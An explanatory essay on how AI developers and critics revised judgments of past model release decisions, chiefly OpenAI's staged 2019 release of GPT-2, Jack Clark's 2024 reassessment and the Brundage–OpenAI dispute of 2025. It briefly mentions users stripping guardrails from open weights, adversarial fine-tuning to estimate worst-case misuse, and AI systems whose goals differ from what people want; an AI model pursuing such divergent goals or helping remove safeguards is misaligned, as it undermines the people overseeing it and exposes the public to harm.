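# How AI developers and critics later revised their judgments of past release decisions

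## Release decisions and what it means to revise a judgment of one

A company that has trained an AI model has to decide who may use it and on what terms. It can publish the model for anyone to download, let people use it on the company's servers, release it in stages, or keep it to itself. These decisions became a public controversy in 2019, when OpenAI at first held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2. Some people who made or criticized such decisions have since said they were mistaken, while others have defended the decisions in hindsight.

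Someone who says "we were wrong" about a release may be admitting bad judgment, or may only mean that circumstances have changed since. It is not always clear which, and the lessons for the next release differ.

### What a developer releases, and what it can take back

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it, most often by fine-tuning, which is a little further training on new examples. The larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 116.8 billion weights. They take up about 65 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick, and the model runs on a single large graphics processor.

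Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the ways of releasing a model along a scale from secrecy to full openness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, has a similar scale. Put together, they look roughly like this:

| Option | What outsiders get | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and sometimes not even the news that the model exists | Nothing to take back |
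| Hosted access | A chat window or app that runs on the developer's servers | Yes |
| Access through an API | A way for other people's programs to send requests to the model, sometimes with fine-tuning | Yes |
| Gated download | The weights, for approved users only | Not reliably |
| Open weights | The weights, for anyone | No |
| Fully open | The weights, training data and code, for anyone | No |

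The term "closed model" usually refers to a model in one of the first three rows. In the rows below, the developer gives out copies of the weights, so the release can't be reversed. This applies even to gated download, because approved users can pass the weights on and the developer cannot monitor them all.

Staged release means moving down the table slowly, or publishing small versions before large ones, with checks in between. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering hosted access first, but the weights leaked 12 days later, as Solaiman recounts. The Chinese developer Z.AI presented its model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but kept the weights back, saying the model had become better at finding security holes than planned. It published them on 28 August, as Cornelißen (2026) reported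 in *GLM-5.3*. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) presents this release as an example of how to do it. Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.AI, so this is not an independent assessment.

Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can close an open one. Download sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users but doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. A developer that regrets publishing a model can therefore only treat the next one differently.

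This is a reason to wait when in doubt, though I would not call it decisive even for a cautious developer.

People who could have used the model during the wait lose that benefit, and a later release does not restore it. Developers also have less control over a closed model than the table indicates. They have to notice misuse before they can cut anyone off, and someone may steal the weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of that as of December 2025.

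### What a release adds

Much of the argument about open weights is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do without it. For example, a model that explains how a pathogen spreads adds little risk if a web search turns up the same explanation. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing marginal risk. The analyst first names the threat and the likely attacker, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily new defences could meet it, and states the assumptions.

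Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Their own preliminary analysis found that the marginal risk was low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Such judgments can become outdated quickly: two and a half years after the February 2024 finding on software flaws, Z.AI delayed releasing its weights over the ability to find them. Kapoor and colleagues had expected the risk to change as models improved.

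In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a broad consensus that marginal risk was the right measure. OpenAI applied this measure that August to its gpt-oss models, its first open weights since GPT-2. The company concluded that the larger model would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to a version of it that OpenAI had deliberately trained for harm.

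Comparing a new release only with existing models can make it look harmless, but those models are themselves earlier releases, and many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. The result also depends on the date of the comparison. A model that added substantial risk in its own year may add none to what is available five years later, so anyone who reassesses an old release has to say which year's alternatives they have in mind. Marginal risk alone also cannot settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not account for the benefits of a release or what is lost by forgoing it, and that it leaves out dangers nobody has thought of yet.

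### Judging by what was known or by what happened

Suppose a developer holds a model back because it fears misuse. A year later, several rivals have released models that are just as good, and no one has come to harm. Was the developer wrong?

A release decision can be judged ex ante, by what the developer could have known when it decided, or ex post, by how things turned out. The two judgments often differ. For example, someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely still made a bad decision.

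Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, argue that the quality of a decision should be judged ex ante, because information that arrives only afterwards is irrelevant to it. But they allow the outcome two indirect uses. It can be a clue to what the decision maker knew, when the judge has no better way of finding out. It can also help in estimating the odds in a series of similar decisions, much as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck helps in estimating how many are red.

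Both uses of outcomes matter for AI. Outsiders seldom see everything a developer saw before a release, so they have some excuse for judging its competence by the result. Releases also come in series, and a harmless one is evidence about the next if the two carry similar risks. A much more capable model may carry different ones.

People still use results where neither excuse applies. This is outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by its result, and Baron and Hershey showed it in their first experiment. They described 15 medical decisions to 20 students and asked them to rate the thinking behind each, from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one description, a man of 55 has chest pain that has forced him to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients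 die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version, and the man dies in the other.

The physician had the same information in both versions. The students rated the decision at 0.85 on average when the man lived and at −0.05 when he died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the decision succeeded. The gap might have been wider if different students had read each version, because many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. When the experimenters asked the last eight students whether results ought to count, seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

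Twenty students is a small sample, but the finding has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision at 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Unlike the students, most of them thought that the result should count. The few who thought it should not still rated the decision higher after a success.

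Knowing the outcome probably distorts judgments of release decisions more than it did in the bypass case, because nobody can give an AI developer a risk figure like 8%. Without such a figure, there is also room for hindsight bias, in which people who know the result overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Baron and Hershey suspected that the bias they found extends to people judging their own decisions, but they did not test this, so their experiment is only suggestive about a developer's regrets over its own releases.

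### What can move a judgment

Four things can change a person's judgment of a release: harm that did or did not appear, new tests of what models can do, the actions of rivals and replicators, and a change in the person's own job or interests. For each case that follows, the reader can ask which of these played a part.

Harm that appears is fairly easy to interpret if someone can trace it to the model. A lack of observed harm is much harder to interpret, because the risk may always have been small or the precautions may have worked. With open weights, harm may also have gone unnoticed, since the developer cannot observe what people do with their copies. If a model stayed closed, there is no record of what its open release would have done.

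New tests depend less on luck. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the larger model for biological and cyber misuse, as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its paper on that work, concluded that the release might add some new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. Such a test can change an ex post view of an old model. It also bears on the ex ante view if the developer could have run it at the time, because what a developer could have known includes what reasonable testing would have shown. People disagree about how much testing is reasonable.

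Withholding a model mostly delays access to its capabilities, and the length of the delay depends on rivals. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends that developers write down in advance what would reopen a decision, such as new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running a model, or evidence that users have removed its guardrails. Such a record would also let people who later judge the decision check the developer's reasoning without reconstructing it from the result.

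A revised judgment may follow a change of job or interests that has nothing to do with the model itself, as when a person moves to another company or a company changes what it sells. Such a change does not always explain the new opinion, since someone who has left a company may be freer to say what they thought all along. The change is a reason to examine the person's or company's argument more closely, but it does not refute that argument.

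### Three kinds of revision

The claim that a release decision was wrong when it was made is the hardest revision to support. It depends on what the decision maker could have known at the time, so pointing to the result is not enough. The speaker needs to show, for example, that the decision maker ignored a warning, skipped a test, or relied on an argument that was already bad.

Someone who says a release decision "was right then but would be wrong now" is claiming that the models, the alternatives or the defences have changed, not that the decision was a mistake. This reasoning can support either releasing or withholding a model. Publishing weights may be sensible for a weak model but reckless for a strong one, while withholding a model may no longer serve a purpose once others have published its equal.

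A revised judgment can still hold that a release was right, but for different reasons. A company that published a model's weights to help researchers might later defend the release on the grounds that it lowered prices. That may be true, but good reasons are easy to find once the outcome is known, so it helps to check whether anyone gave them at the time.

People seldom say which of these they mean, and some slide from one to another within a paragraph. The cases span seven years:

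| Decision | Date of decision | Who looked back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 | 2019 | Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time, in 2024 |
| The same release | 2019 | OpenAI and its former policy researcher Miles Brundage |
| The same release | 2019 | Connor Leahy and other outsiders |
| Chatbots that Google and Anthropic held back | 2022 | Google and Anthropic |
| OpenAI's years without a new open-weight language model | 2019 to August 2025 | Sam Altman, its chief executive, in his "wrong side of history" remark |
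| Meta's open-weight Llama models | From 2023 | Meta |
| Open-weight releases generally | From 2023 | Critics who became less worried |
| Open-weight releases generally | From 2023 | Critics and former supporters who became more worried |
| The withholding of Anthropic's Claude Mythos | 2026 | People who took a second look at GPT-2 |

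## Jack Clark's 2024 reassessment of the GPT-2 decision

Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and helped make the decision to hold back GPT-2. Five years later, as a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, Clark published an essay on what OpenAI had got right and wrong. Clark mainly concluded that OpenAI had foreseen real dangers but misjudged when they would arrive and how serious they would be.

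### The decision in 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text, which let it continue almost any opening that a user typed. Clark and six others announced the model on 14 February 2019 in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*. *Better language models* reported that on familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of GPT-2's attempts were reasonable. The model also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires that burned under water.

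The signatories expected models like this to lead to writing assistants, better chatbots, translation and speech recognition. They also listed four ways in which people might misuse them:

- to generate misleading news articles
- to impersonate others online
- to automate abusive or faked posts on social media
- to automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money)

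OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, its training data and its training code, and published only a version about 8% as large. The signatories called this an experiment and said they were not sure it was the right decision. They knew other researchers could build the same model, but hoped to limit who did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

OpenAI at first promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and did not announce a plan to publish the larger versions of GPT-2 in steps. It introduced the term "staged release" in May 2019, and MIT Technology Review described the change that year as a revision of OpenAI's stance. By November, OpenAI was calling staged release its "original" plan.

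| Month in 2019 | Version published | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | Announced GPT-2 and withheld the larger versions |
| May | 355 million | Published sample outputs from all four sizes and shared the two larger models with selected partners |
| August | 774 million | Published its six-month follow-up |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published the full model and a final report |

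(OpenAI at first gave the sizes of the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

In May, OpenAI judged that the 355-million-parameter version carried much less risk than the full model, and that many others could already train a model as good. This was an argument about marginal risk, though the company did not use the term.

OpenAI's August follow-up described more worrying results. Researchers at Cornell University had shown people news stories written by GPT-2, and 72% of one group found them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 stories, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, though it released a larger one in the same post.

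By November the Cornell researchers had credibility scores out of ten for text from three sizes of GPT-2: 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, OpenAI was more inclined to release it. There was also evidence against release. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but the company had estimated in August that a usable detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy.

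OpenAI released the full model anyway, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Other developers had published larger models since August, so the company was no longer withholding much. It said it had kept to its staged release plan partly to give future developers a complete example.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), which Clark co-wrote, describes how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2. The authors monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Some people there talked about misusing GPT-2. The authors attributed this talk to press coverage of the February announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. Those involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and the authors found no sign that anyone was writing code for spam or phishing. They concluded that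 threats from less skilled people were "not as immediate as we previously thought". They could not rule out work by criminals or governments, and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

So Clark had already put his name to one correction about timing nine months after the decision.

### OpenAI's correction in 2022

In March 2022, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* gave the company's first official correction about the kinds of misuse to expect. OpenAI had offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an API since June 2020, which let it watch for misuse.

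OpenAI had paid particular attention to influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway public opinion by deception. It had since stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. The company had not anticipated some of this misuse, and had not expected other kinds to be so common.

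The mistaken forecast also led OpenAI to limit the length of GPT-3's output, because past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading texts by hand. The company then tested longer texts and found that the limits had little effect on how often customers broke the rules. It came to think that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater danger.

OpenAI's 2019 list of possible misuses included spam, so this correction is partly about how much weight each misuse deserved. The shortage of influence operations among GPT-3's API customers is also weak evidence about what people did with models they had downloaded. Those customers could expect OpenAI to watch them and cut them off, so a professional propagandist had good reason to use something else.

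OpenAI also wrote that it had learned far more about misuse from deployment than it could have from research alone. That may well be right, but the company's business depended on deployment.

### What Clark concluded in 2024

In *GPT-2 five years later* (June 2024), Clark reconsidered whether it had been sensible to hold back GPT-2, a question OpenAI's 2022 post on GPT-3 had not addressed. Clark judged that all the benefits and misuses listed in 2019 had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later. Clark also thought the misuses had so far mattered less than OpenAI had expected.

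| Misuse forecast in February 2019 | Evidence OpenAI reported during 2019 | Clark's verdict in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading news articles | Cornell's surveys of how credible readers found them | Happened, but later and less severely |
| Impersonating others online | None | The same, and Clark singles this out as a claim without an experiment |
| Abusive or faked social media posts | Middlebury's tests with extremist propaganda | The same |
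| Spam and phishing | Some discussion in forums, but no code | The same |
| Not forecast: low-grade text published to make money | None | Probably the most disruptive use so far |

Clark judged the four misuses together and gave no example of any of them. His claim that they all happened is plausible, but readers have to take it on trust.

The staged release might explain why so little harm followed in 2019, but it can hardly account for the later years, since anyone could download the full model from November 2019 onward.

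Clark traced part of the error to a wrong idea of who would misuse the technology. OpenAI's staff had imagined what an evil OpenAI would do with it, but few organisations have that much skill and money, even among intelligence agencies. Misuse spread once the tools became simple enough for anybody to use. Solaiman and colleagues had already warned in 2019 that an easy interface could turn unskilled people into a threat. Clark's examples of such interfaces include ChatGPT and Claude, which both run on closed models. Keeping the weights private therefore does not prevent this kind of misuse, though it lets the developer act against it.

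### Forecasts without experiments

Clark drew five lessons from the episode, two of them about forecasting. One is that someone who can see that a misuse is technically possible still cannot say when it will happen or how much damage it will do. Clark compared this to trading, where a person can be right about the market and go bankrupt before it turns. The other is that people in an AI lab tend to predict what others will do by imagining what they and their colleagues would do, which skews their sense of what is likely.

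Clark also concluded that strong claims need strong evidence, and that OpenAI had not run enough experiments to support its claims. This is the closest he came to saying that the decision was wrong given what OpenAI could have known at the time. OpenAI could have tested the impersonation claim before it announced anything by asking volunteers to tell imitated messages from real ones.

Clark made an exception for a study that compared synthetic news with real news, presumably the Cornell work. But OpenAI didn't report those results until August. When it announced the decision in February, it published no such experiment, even for the forecast that later had the best support.

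OpenAI's decision to delay can reasonably be defended, though the confidence with which it described the danger may be harder to justify. The public lost little by waiting nine months for a text generator, and a precaution with small downsides needs less evidence than one with large downsides. OpenAI also used the delay to gather some of the missing evidence. However, it could have done at least some of that work privately first, then matched its public claims to what it found.

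### Whether holding back provoked replications

Clark also thought OpenAI had provoked a reaction by breaking with the custom of publishing models. Critics at the time had called the decision a marketing stunt, a betrayal of the openness in OpenAI's name, or the work of young people who did not understand the world they were making claims about. Clark suspected that fewer people would have built their own versions if OpenAI had published GPT-2, because fewer would have wanted to prove the company wrong.

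Clark's examples were Salesforce's CTRL, OpenGPT-2 from a group at Brown University, and GROVER from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington.

OpenAI's reports from 2019 support this only in part. By August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a version of the full size. Several developers were copying OpenAI's caution:

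- Hugging Face, a company that builds language tools, decided not to release its large model.
- GROVER's developers at first kept back their largest versions and gave other researchers early access.
- AI21 Labs, a startup, released only a model of the same size as the versions of GPT-2 and GROVER that were already public.
- Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, replicated GPT-2 and then decided not to publish it.

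Salesforce did publish CTRL, but with an analysis of its effects on society. It had first tried out a review process that grew out of work at the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and researchers. Of Clark's three examples, only OpenGPT-2 clearly fits the theory. Its makers published it that August, partly to show that it could be done.

OpenAI was reporting on the success of its own policy, though, and Solaiman and colleagues admitted that they mostly could not find out how far other groups had got. Clark's suspicion was also about how many groups built such models, including those that kept them private. More than five in six months is a lot, but nobody can know how many would have built one anyway. Nvidia, the chip maker, trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion weights that year, more than five times the size of OpenAI's, and an ordinary wish to build bigger models would be enough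 to explain that.

The number of replications may not be the best measure. If OpenAI had published the full model in February, few people would have needed to replicate it, because they could have downloaded it. The risk depends on when the public first got a model that good. With OpenAI holding back, that happened in August, assuming OpenGPT-2 was about as good as the original. By this measure, the policy gained roughly six months, even if it also annoyed people into building copies.

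It was already known in 2019 that others would probably replicate GPT-2. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said that staging the release was not particularly useful because others could easily repeat the work, though it might set a precedent. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes the remark. OpenAI had acknowledged in its announcement that others could repeat the work, and it hoped the staged release would set a precedent.

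### The falling cost of training

Clark's last lesson was that controlling the future is difficult, and he supported it with a rough calculation. A public estimate put the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at about $50,000, which Clark doubled to $100,000 to be conservative. By 2024, cheaper computing and better methods had cut the cost to about $250, which he doubled to $500.

$100,000 ÷ $500 = 200

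So the cost fell 200-fold in five years. Clark doubled both figures, so the doubling doesn't affect this ratio. A cautious estimate would compare the lower 2019 figure with the higher 2024 one, which still gives a 100-fold fall. In *GPT-2 five years later*, a short post about the essay, Willison (2024) put the 2024 cost at only about $20 for a model in GPT-2's class, but didn't say which of the four sizes he meant.

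If the cost fell at a steady rate, a 200-fold drop over five years means it halved about every eight months. During the nine months of the staged release, it would have fallen from $100,000 to about $45,000. Someone with only $10,000 to spend would have had to wait a little over two years.

Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology that gets so much cheaper so fast. This seems right for any fixed level of ability, at least in the long run. But it is a stronger argument against a permanent ban than against what OpenAI did. In February 2019 the company had said only that it wanted to limit which organisations could copy GPT-2 at first and to give people time to talk. Falling costs reduce the time that a delay can gain, but that time may still be worth having.

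How much a delay helps depends on the model. Suppose that a new model costs $100 million to train and has some dangerous ability. If costs fell as they did for GPT-2, an equally capable model would cost $500,000 five years later, which many more groups could afford. Five years might be enough to repair most of the software flaws that the model could find, but the delay would help little against a danger for which nobody has a defence. Copying a model also takes data and skilled people, and training costs may not keep falling at the same rate.

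### The policies Clark opposed and the one Clark kept

Clark was writing at a time when many people in AI policy were arguing for strict rules on the strength of predicted dangers, and saw in this the same kind of reasoning that had led OpenAI to hold back GPT-2. The essay describes growing disagreement with several ideas:

- requiring a licence to develop AI systems
- making it harder or more expensive to deploy large open-source models
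- shutting down AI development worldwide for a period
- creating new government bodies whose rules would stand in the way of deployment
- using the word "safety" to justify oversight that rests on no measured risk or worked-out threat

Clark granted that these ideas were attempts to deal with hard problems. Clark's main objection was that governments seldom give back power, so a law based on a bad forecast would outlast the forecast. Clark cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which appears to have discouraged reactor construction, as a warning.

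GPT-2 supports only half of this argument. It is a good example of experts being wrong about timing and severity, but it isn't evidence that governments keep power, because one company chose to delay the release and the delay ended within nine months. For the claim about governments, Clark relied on history in general and the one example from nuclear power. A supporter of licensing could accept everything Clark wrote about GPT-2 and reply that a law can have an expiry date or apply only to models that have failed a specific test.

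By 2024 Clark was also at Anthropic, one of the companies that a licensing law would have covered, so he may have had an interest in opposing one. But Anthropic sold access to closed models, so it had nothing obvious to gain from his support for open-source developers. His admission that OpenAI had made claims without enough evidence was also unflattering to him.

Clark was still confident in one recommendation from the February 2019 announcement, that governments should monitor the effects and spread of AI and measure its capabilities. Many disputes about AI policy depend on how fast particular abilities are improving, so better measurements would help whichever side was right. Clark preferred to argue for a few policies like this, which would be useful in any future, rather than for rules designed around one prediction.

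Clark was open to changing his mind. He thought significant regulation might be necessary after all if the technology kept improving as expected, but he was not sure that anyone had properly considered its downsides.

### What Clark has said since

Clark has since become more worried. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech given at a conference in Berkeley and published in October 2025, Clark (2025) described current AI as "a real and mysterious creature" and said he was deeply afraid. He also recalled walking around OpenAI's office during the GPT-2 period with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and feeling that they were "seeing around a corner" that others did not know was there.

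In 2024 Clark worried that the novelty of GPT-2 had clouded OpenAI's understanding of it. OpenAI's staff could have misjudged what people would do with GPT-2 even if they were right that larger models would become far more capable.

Clark's policy advice in the speech had changed less than his mood. He still recommended monitoring, but with more compulsion. He urged the public to force AI companies to share data on jobs and mental health, and to publish details about systems whose goals differ from what people want.

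Clark's view changed more clearly in 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. In *Self-sustaining AI viruses*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark called such statements an essential prerequisite for dealing with the problem and added that some levels of intelligence might, for now, be "too dangerous to reach for". Two years earlier, he had listed a worldwide halt among the ideas he distrusted.

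The signatories were asking for the means to slow down, not yet for a halt, so Clark could support them without abandoning the 2024 position. Clark had recommended measures that would be useful in many possible futures, and a tool that governments may never need to use is close to that. But Clark now took seriously the possibility that governments would need it. The reason given in the statement was also new. AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it, whereas Clark's 2024 reassessment had concerned a model that wrote passable news stories.

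Clark did not revisit the GPT-2 decision in either the speech or the newsletter, so the 2024 judgment stands. Clark had warned that people in AI labs are bad at predicting when a danger will arrive and how severe it will be, which raises the question of how that warning applies to the newer fears. Such predictions can be wrong in either direction, and a danger may also arrive sooner than expected.

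In a September 2026 interview, Clark called slowing AI a "collective action problem" (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*, 2026). That means each company has reason to keep going unless the others stop too. OpenAI had faced a small version of this problem with GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues recalled that before the announcement, the company did not know whether other labs would publish similar systems, or how soon.

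## OpenAI and Miles Brundage on whether the GPT-2 caution was excessive

Nine months after Clark's essay, OpenAI published its own explanation of why it had held GPT-2 back. It said it had been mistaken about how AI would progress, whereas Clark had blamed poor forecasts of misuse. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had helped plan the release, replied that the company was rewriting its history.

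### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI's long safety statement from March 2025, *How we think about safety and alignment*, has only one sentence about GPT-2. That sentence is part of an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task at least as well as a person.

OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, when systems that solved toy problems would become systems that changed the world. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise by treating weak systems as if they were already dangerous, with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI wrote that it had approached GPT-2 this way.

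OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. It reasons that each system is similar enough to the next that a developer makes the next one safe by learning from the current one's problems. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and expects it to show how people misuse its models, give society time to adapt, and bring people the benefits sooner. It concluded that if progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

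OpenAI allowed for exceptions because it expected that some future models might carry unacceptable risks even given their benefits. In those cases, it might test a model in a secure setting, offer it only to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed rather than the AI itself. Anyone thinking of publishing a capable model's weights should first consider how a malicious user could alter them.

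The passage doesn't make clear whether OpenAI thinks it made a mistake in 2019. "Outsized" suggests that it was too careful, but the argument also makes the caution sound sensible for anyone who expected a sudden jump. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, took the passage as a concession to critics who had called the fears of misuse overblown. The tone supports that reading, but OpenAI did not discuss whether the feared misuse had happened, which was what Clark and the critics of 2019 were arguing about.

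### Two versions of the wording

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted the same passage in different words. Other parts of the statement differ as well:

| Subject | Text that Mowshowitz quoted | OpenAI's current text |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of caution | "disproportionate to their apparent power" | "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" |
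| What the caution is for | Not mentioned | Safety lessons come from it |
| GPT-2 | "we didn't release the model" | "we initially didn't release the model" |
| Name of the fifth principle | Shared responsibility | Community effort |

"Disproportionate", the word Mowshowitz quoted, almost certainly came first. Nolan was already quoting "outsized" on 7 March 2025, and OpenAI's text still has that word. If Mowshowitz had quoted a later version, OpenAI would have had to change the word and then change it back. Mowshowitz may have copied the statement just after publication or worked from an advance copy. OpenAI's text has no note about the edit, so it doesn't show whether criticism was the reason.

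The edited version is less critical of the people who made the decision. "Disproportionate" more or less means the caution was an error, and a reader of the earlier sentence might think that OpenAI never released GPT-2 at all. But both versions leave out the staged release and attribute the caution to the expectation of a sudden jump, which are the two things Brundage objected to.

### Brundage's reply

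Brundage praised most of the statement in his reply on X. His first complaint about the GPT-2 passage was that OpenAI had contrasted the release with iterative deployment, when the release was an early example of that approach. OpenAI had published the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, which Brundage called "100% consistent" with the company's current philosophy.

The 2019 record mostly supports Brundage, since OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes and reported what it had learned between releases. His "100%" is too strong, since OpenAI had not announced such a plan at the start. OpenAI also released the model's weights at each stage, which was a reason to take smaller steps with GPT-2 than it later took with ChatGPT.

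Brundage also wrote that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* adds that they approved of it given the information available at the time. This is the right kind of evidence for judging the decision without hindsight, because it concerns what informed people thought before they knew the result. But Brundage named none of these experts in the remarks that Nolan quotes, and many academic AI researchers had thought the opposite. The two groups may have disagreed because they had different publishing habits. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI called the release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where people who find a flaw commonly give the software's maker time to fix it before they publish. AI researchers were used to publishing their models at once.

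Brundage's most serious objection was about future decisions. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which people who raise concerns are treated as alarmists and must provide "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone acts. Without it, the company would keep releasing models. He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

OpenAI's statement as a whole does not set so high a bar for acting on risks. It recommends acting before they fully materialise, even when a model is causing no harm and is far from release. Brundage's criticism is stronger against the GPT-2 passage alone. That passage mentions no other withheld model and presents GPT-2 as an example of an approach the company has given up.

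Both sides had something to gain. Brundage was defending a decision he had helped to make, and The Decoder pointed out that learning from deployment suits a company that makes money from deployment. Statements from around 2019 are better evidence of the motive than either side's interests.

### The reasons OpenAI gave in 2019

Brundage asked what part of the GPT-2 release had rested on thinking of AGI as a sudden jump, and answered: "None of it."

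OpenAI's February 2019 announcement supports Brundage. OpenAI gave malicious use as its reason for withholding the model and quoted its charter's prediction that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. It wrote that GPT-2 might be the beginning of such concerns, which it expected to "grow over time". *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise gives two motives, fear of misuse and a wish to start a discussion about what researchers should publish.

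The idea of withholding a model for these reasons predates GPT-2. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis on how AI researchers share their work, traces it to a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI. Brundage was the report's first author, and his co-authors included OpenAI staff. They asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold publication of a finding for security reasons. Shevlane contrasts this concern with the better-known fear of a superintelligent machine that pursues its own goals. With malicious use, a person supplies the bad intention, so even a fairly weak system can be dangerous.

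Shevlane also interviewed OpenAI staff. A senior member, whom he calls Cameron, recalled that colleagues who tried GPT-2 internally wondered whether they had made "deep fakes for text". Some urged OpenAI not to release it before the US midterm elections in November 2018. Around the end of that year, Cameron was using GPT-2 to write fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and was startled by how good it had become.

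OpenAI also faced competition. In January 2019, Google researchers described a related system and listed generating long, realistic articles among its exciting potential applications. Cameron and others at OpenAI expected Google to release its work in the usual way, and wanted to shape the discussion first.

But Cameron also described something close to the practice run in OpenAI's 2025 account. According to Cameron, withholding GPT-2 was partly symbolic. Staff thought progress was rapid and would get faster, so they wanted to change publication norms early, "when it will seem like a big joke", and have them ready for when they mattered in about five years. So some people at OpenAI knowingly took more care than GPT-2 alone required.

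OpenAI was therefore right that the caution was partly a rehearsal but, on this evidence, wrong about the reason for it. People can rehearse without expecting a sudden jump. Cameron expected the danger to grow over several years, and practising on a weak model is more useful if later models resemble it.

Shevlane conducted the interviews between 2019 and 2021, and people who had already been through the controversy may have given neater reasons than they had at the time. Some staff may also have believed in a sudden jump without writing it down. Still, OpenAI's 2025 statement cites no document or witness for the motive it describes, and Brundage, who was at OpenAI at the time, denies it.

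### Objections to learning by deployment

OpenAI's current doctrine of iterative deployment could be right even if its account of GPT-2's history is wrong. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubted the doctrine itself. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time, and that some of OpenAI's new systems might differ significantly from anything it had deployed before.

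This exposes a gap in OpenAI's argument. Even if AGI does not arrive at a single moment, the steps between releases may be large. If a company's models improve smoothly in the laboratory but it releases one only every year or two, the public will still see jumps. Mowshowitz thought several had already happened, and listed GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research tool Deep Research as plausible cases. He worried most about a future step at which models become more dangerous and the usual safety methods stop working at the same time.

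Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, warned that gradual rollouts could expose the world to harmful capabilities before anyone had fully dealt with them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the company, described the statement as marketing and an excuse for releasing models without proper testing.

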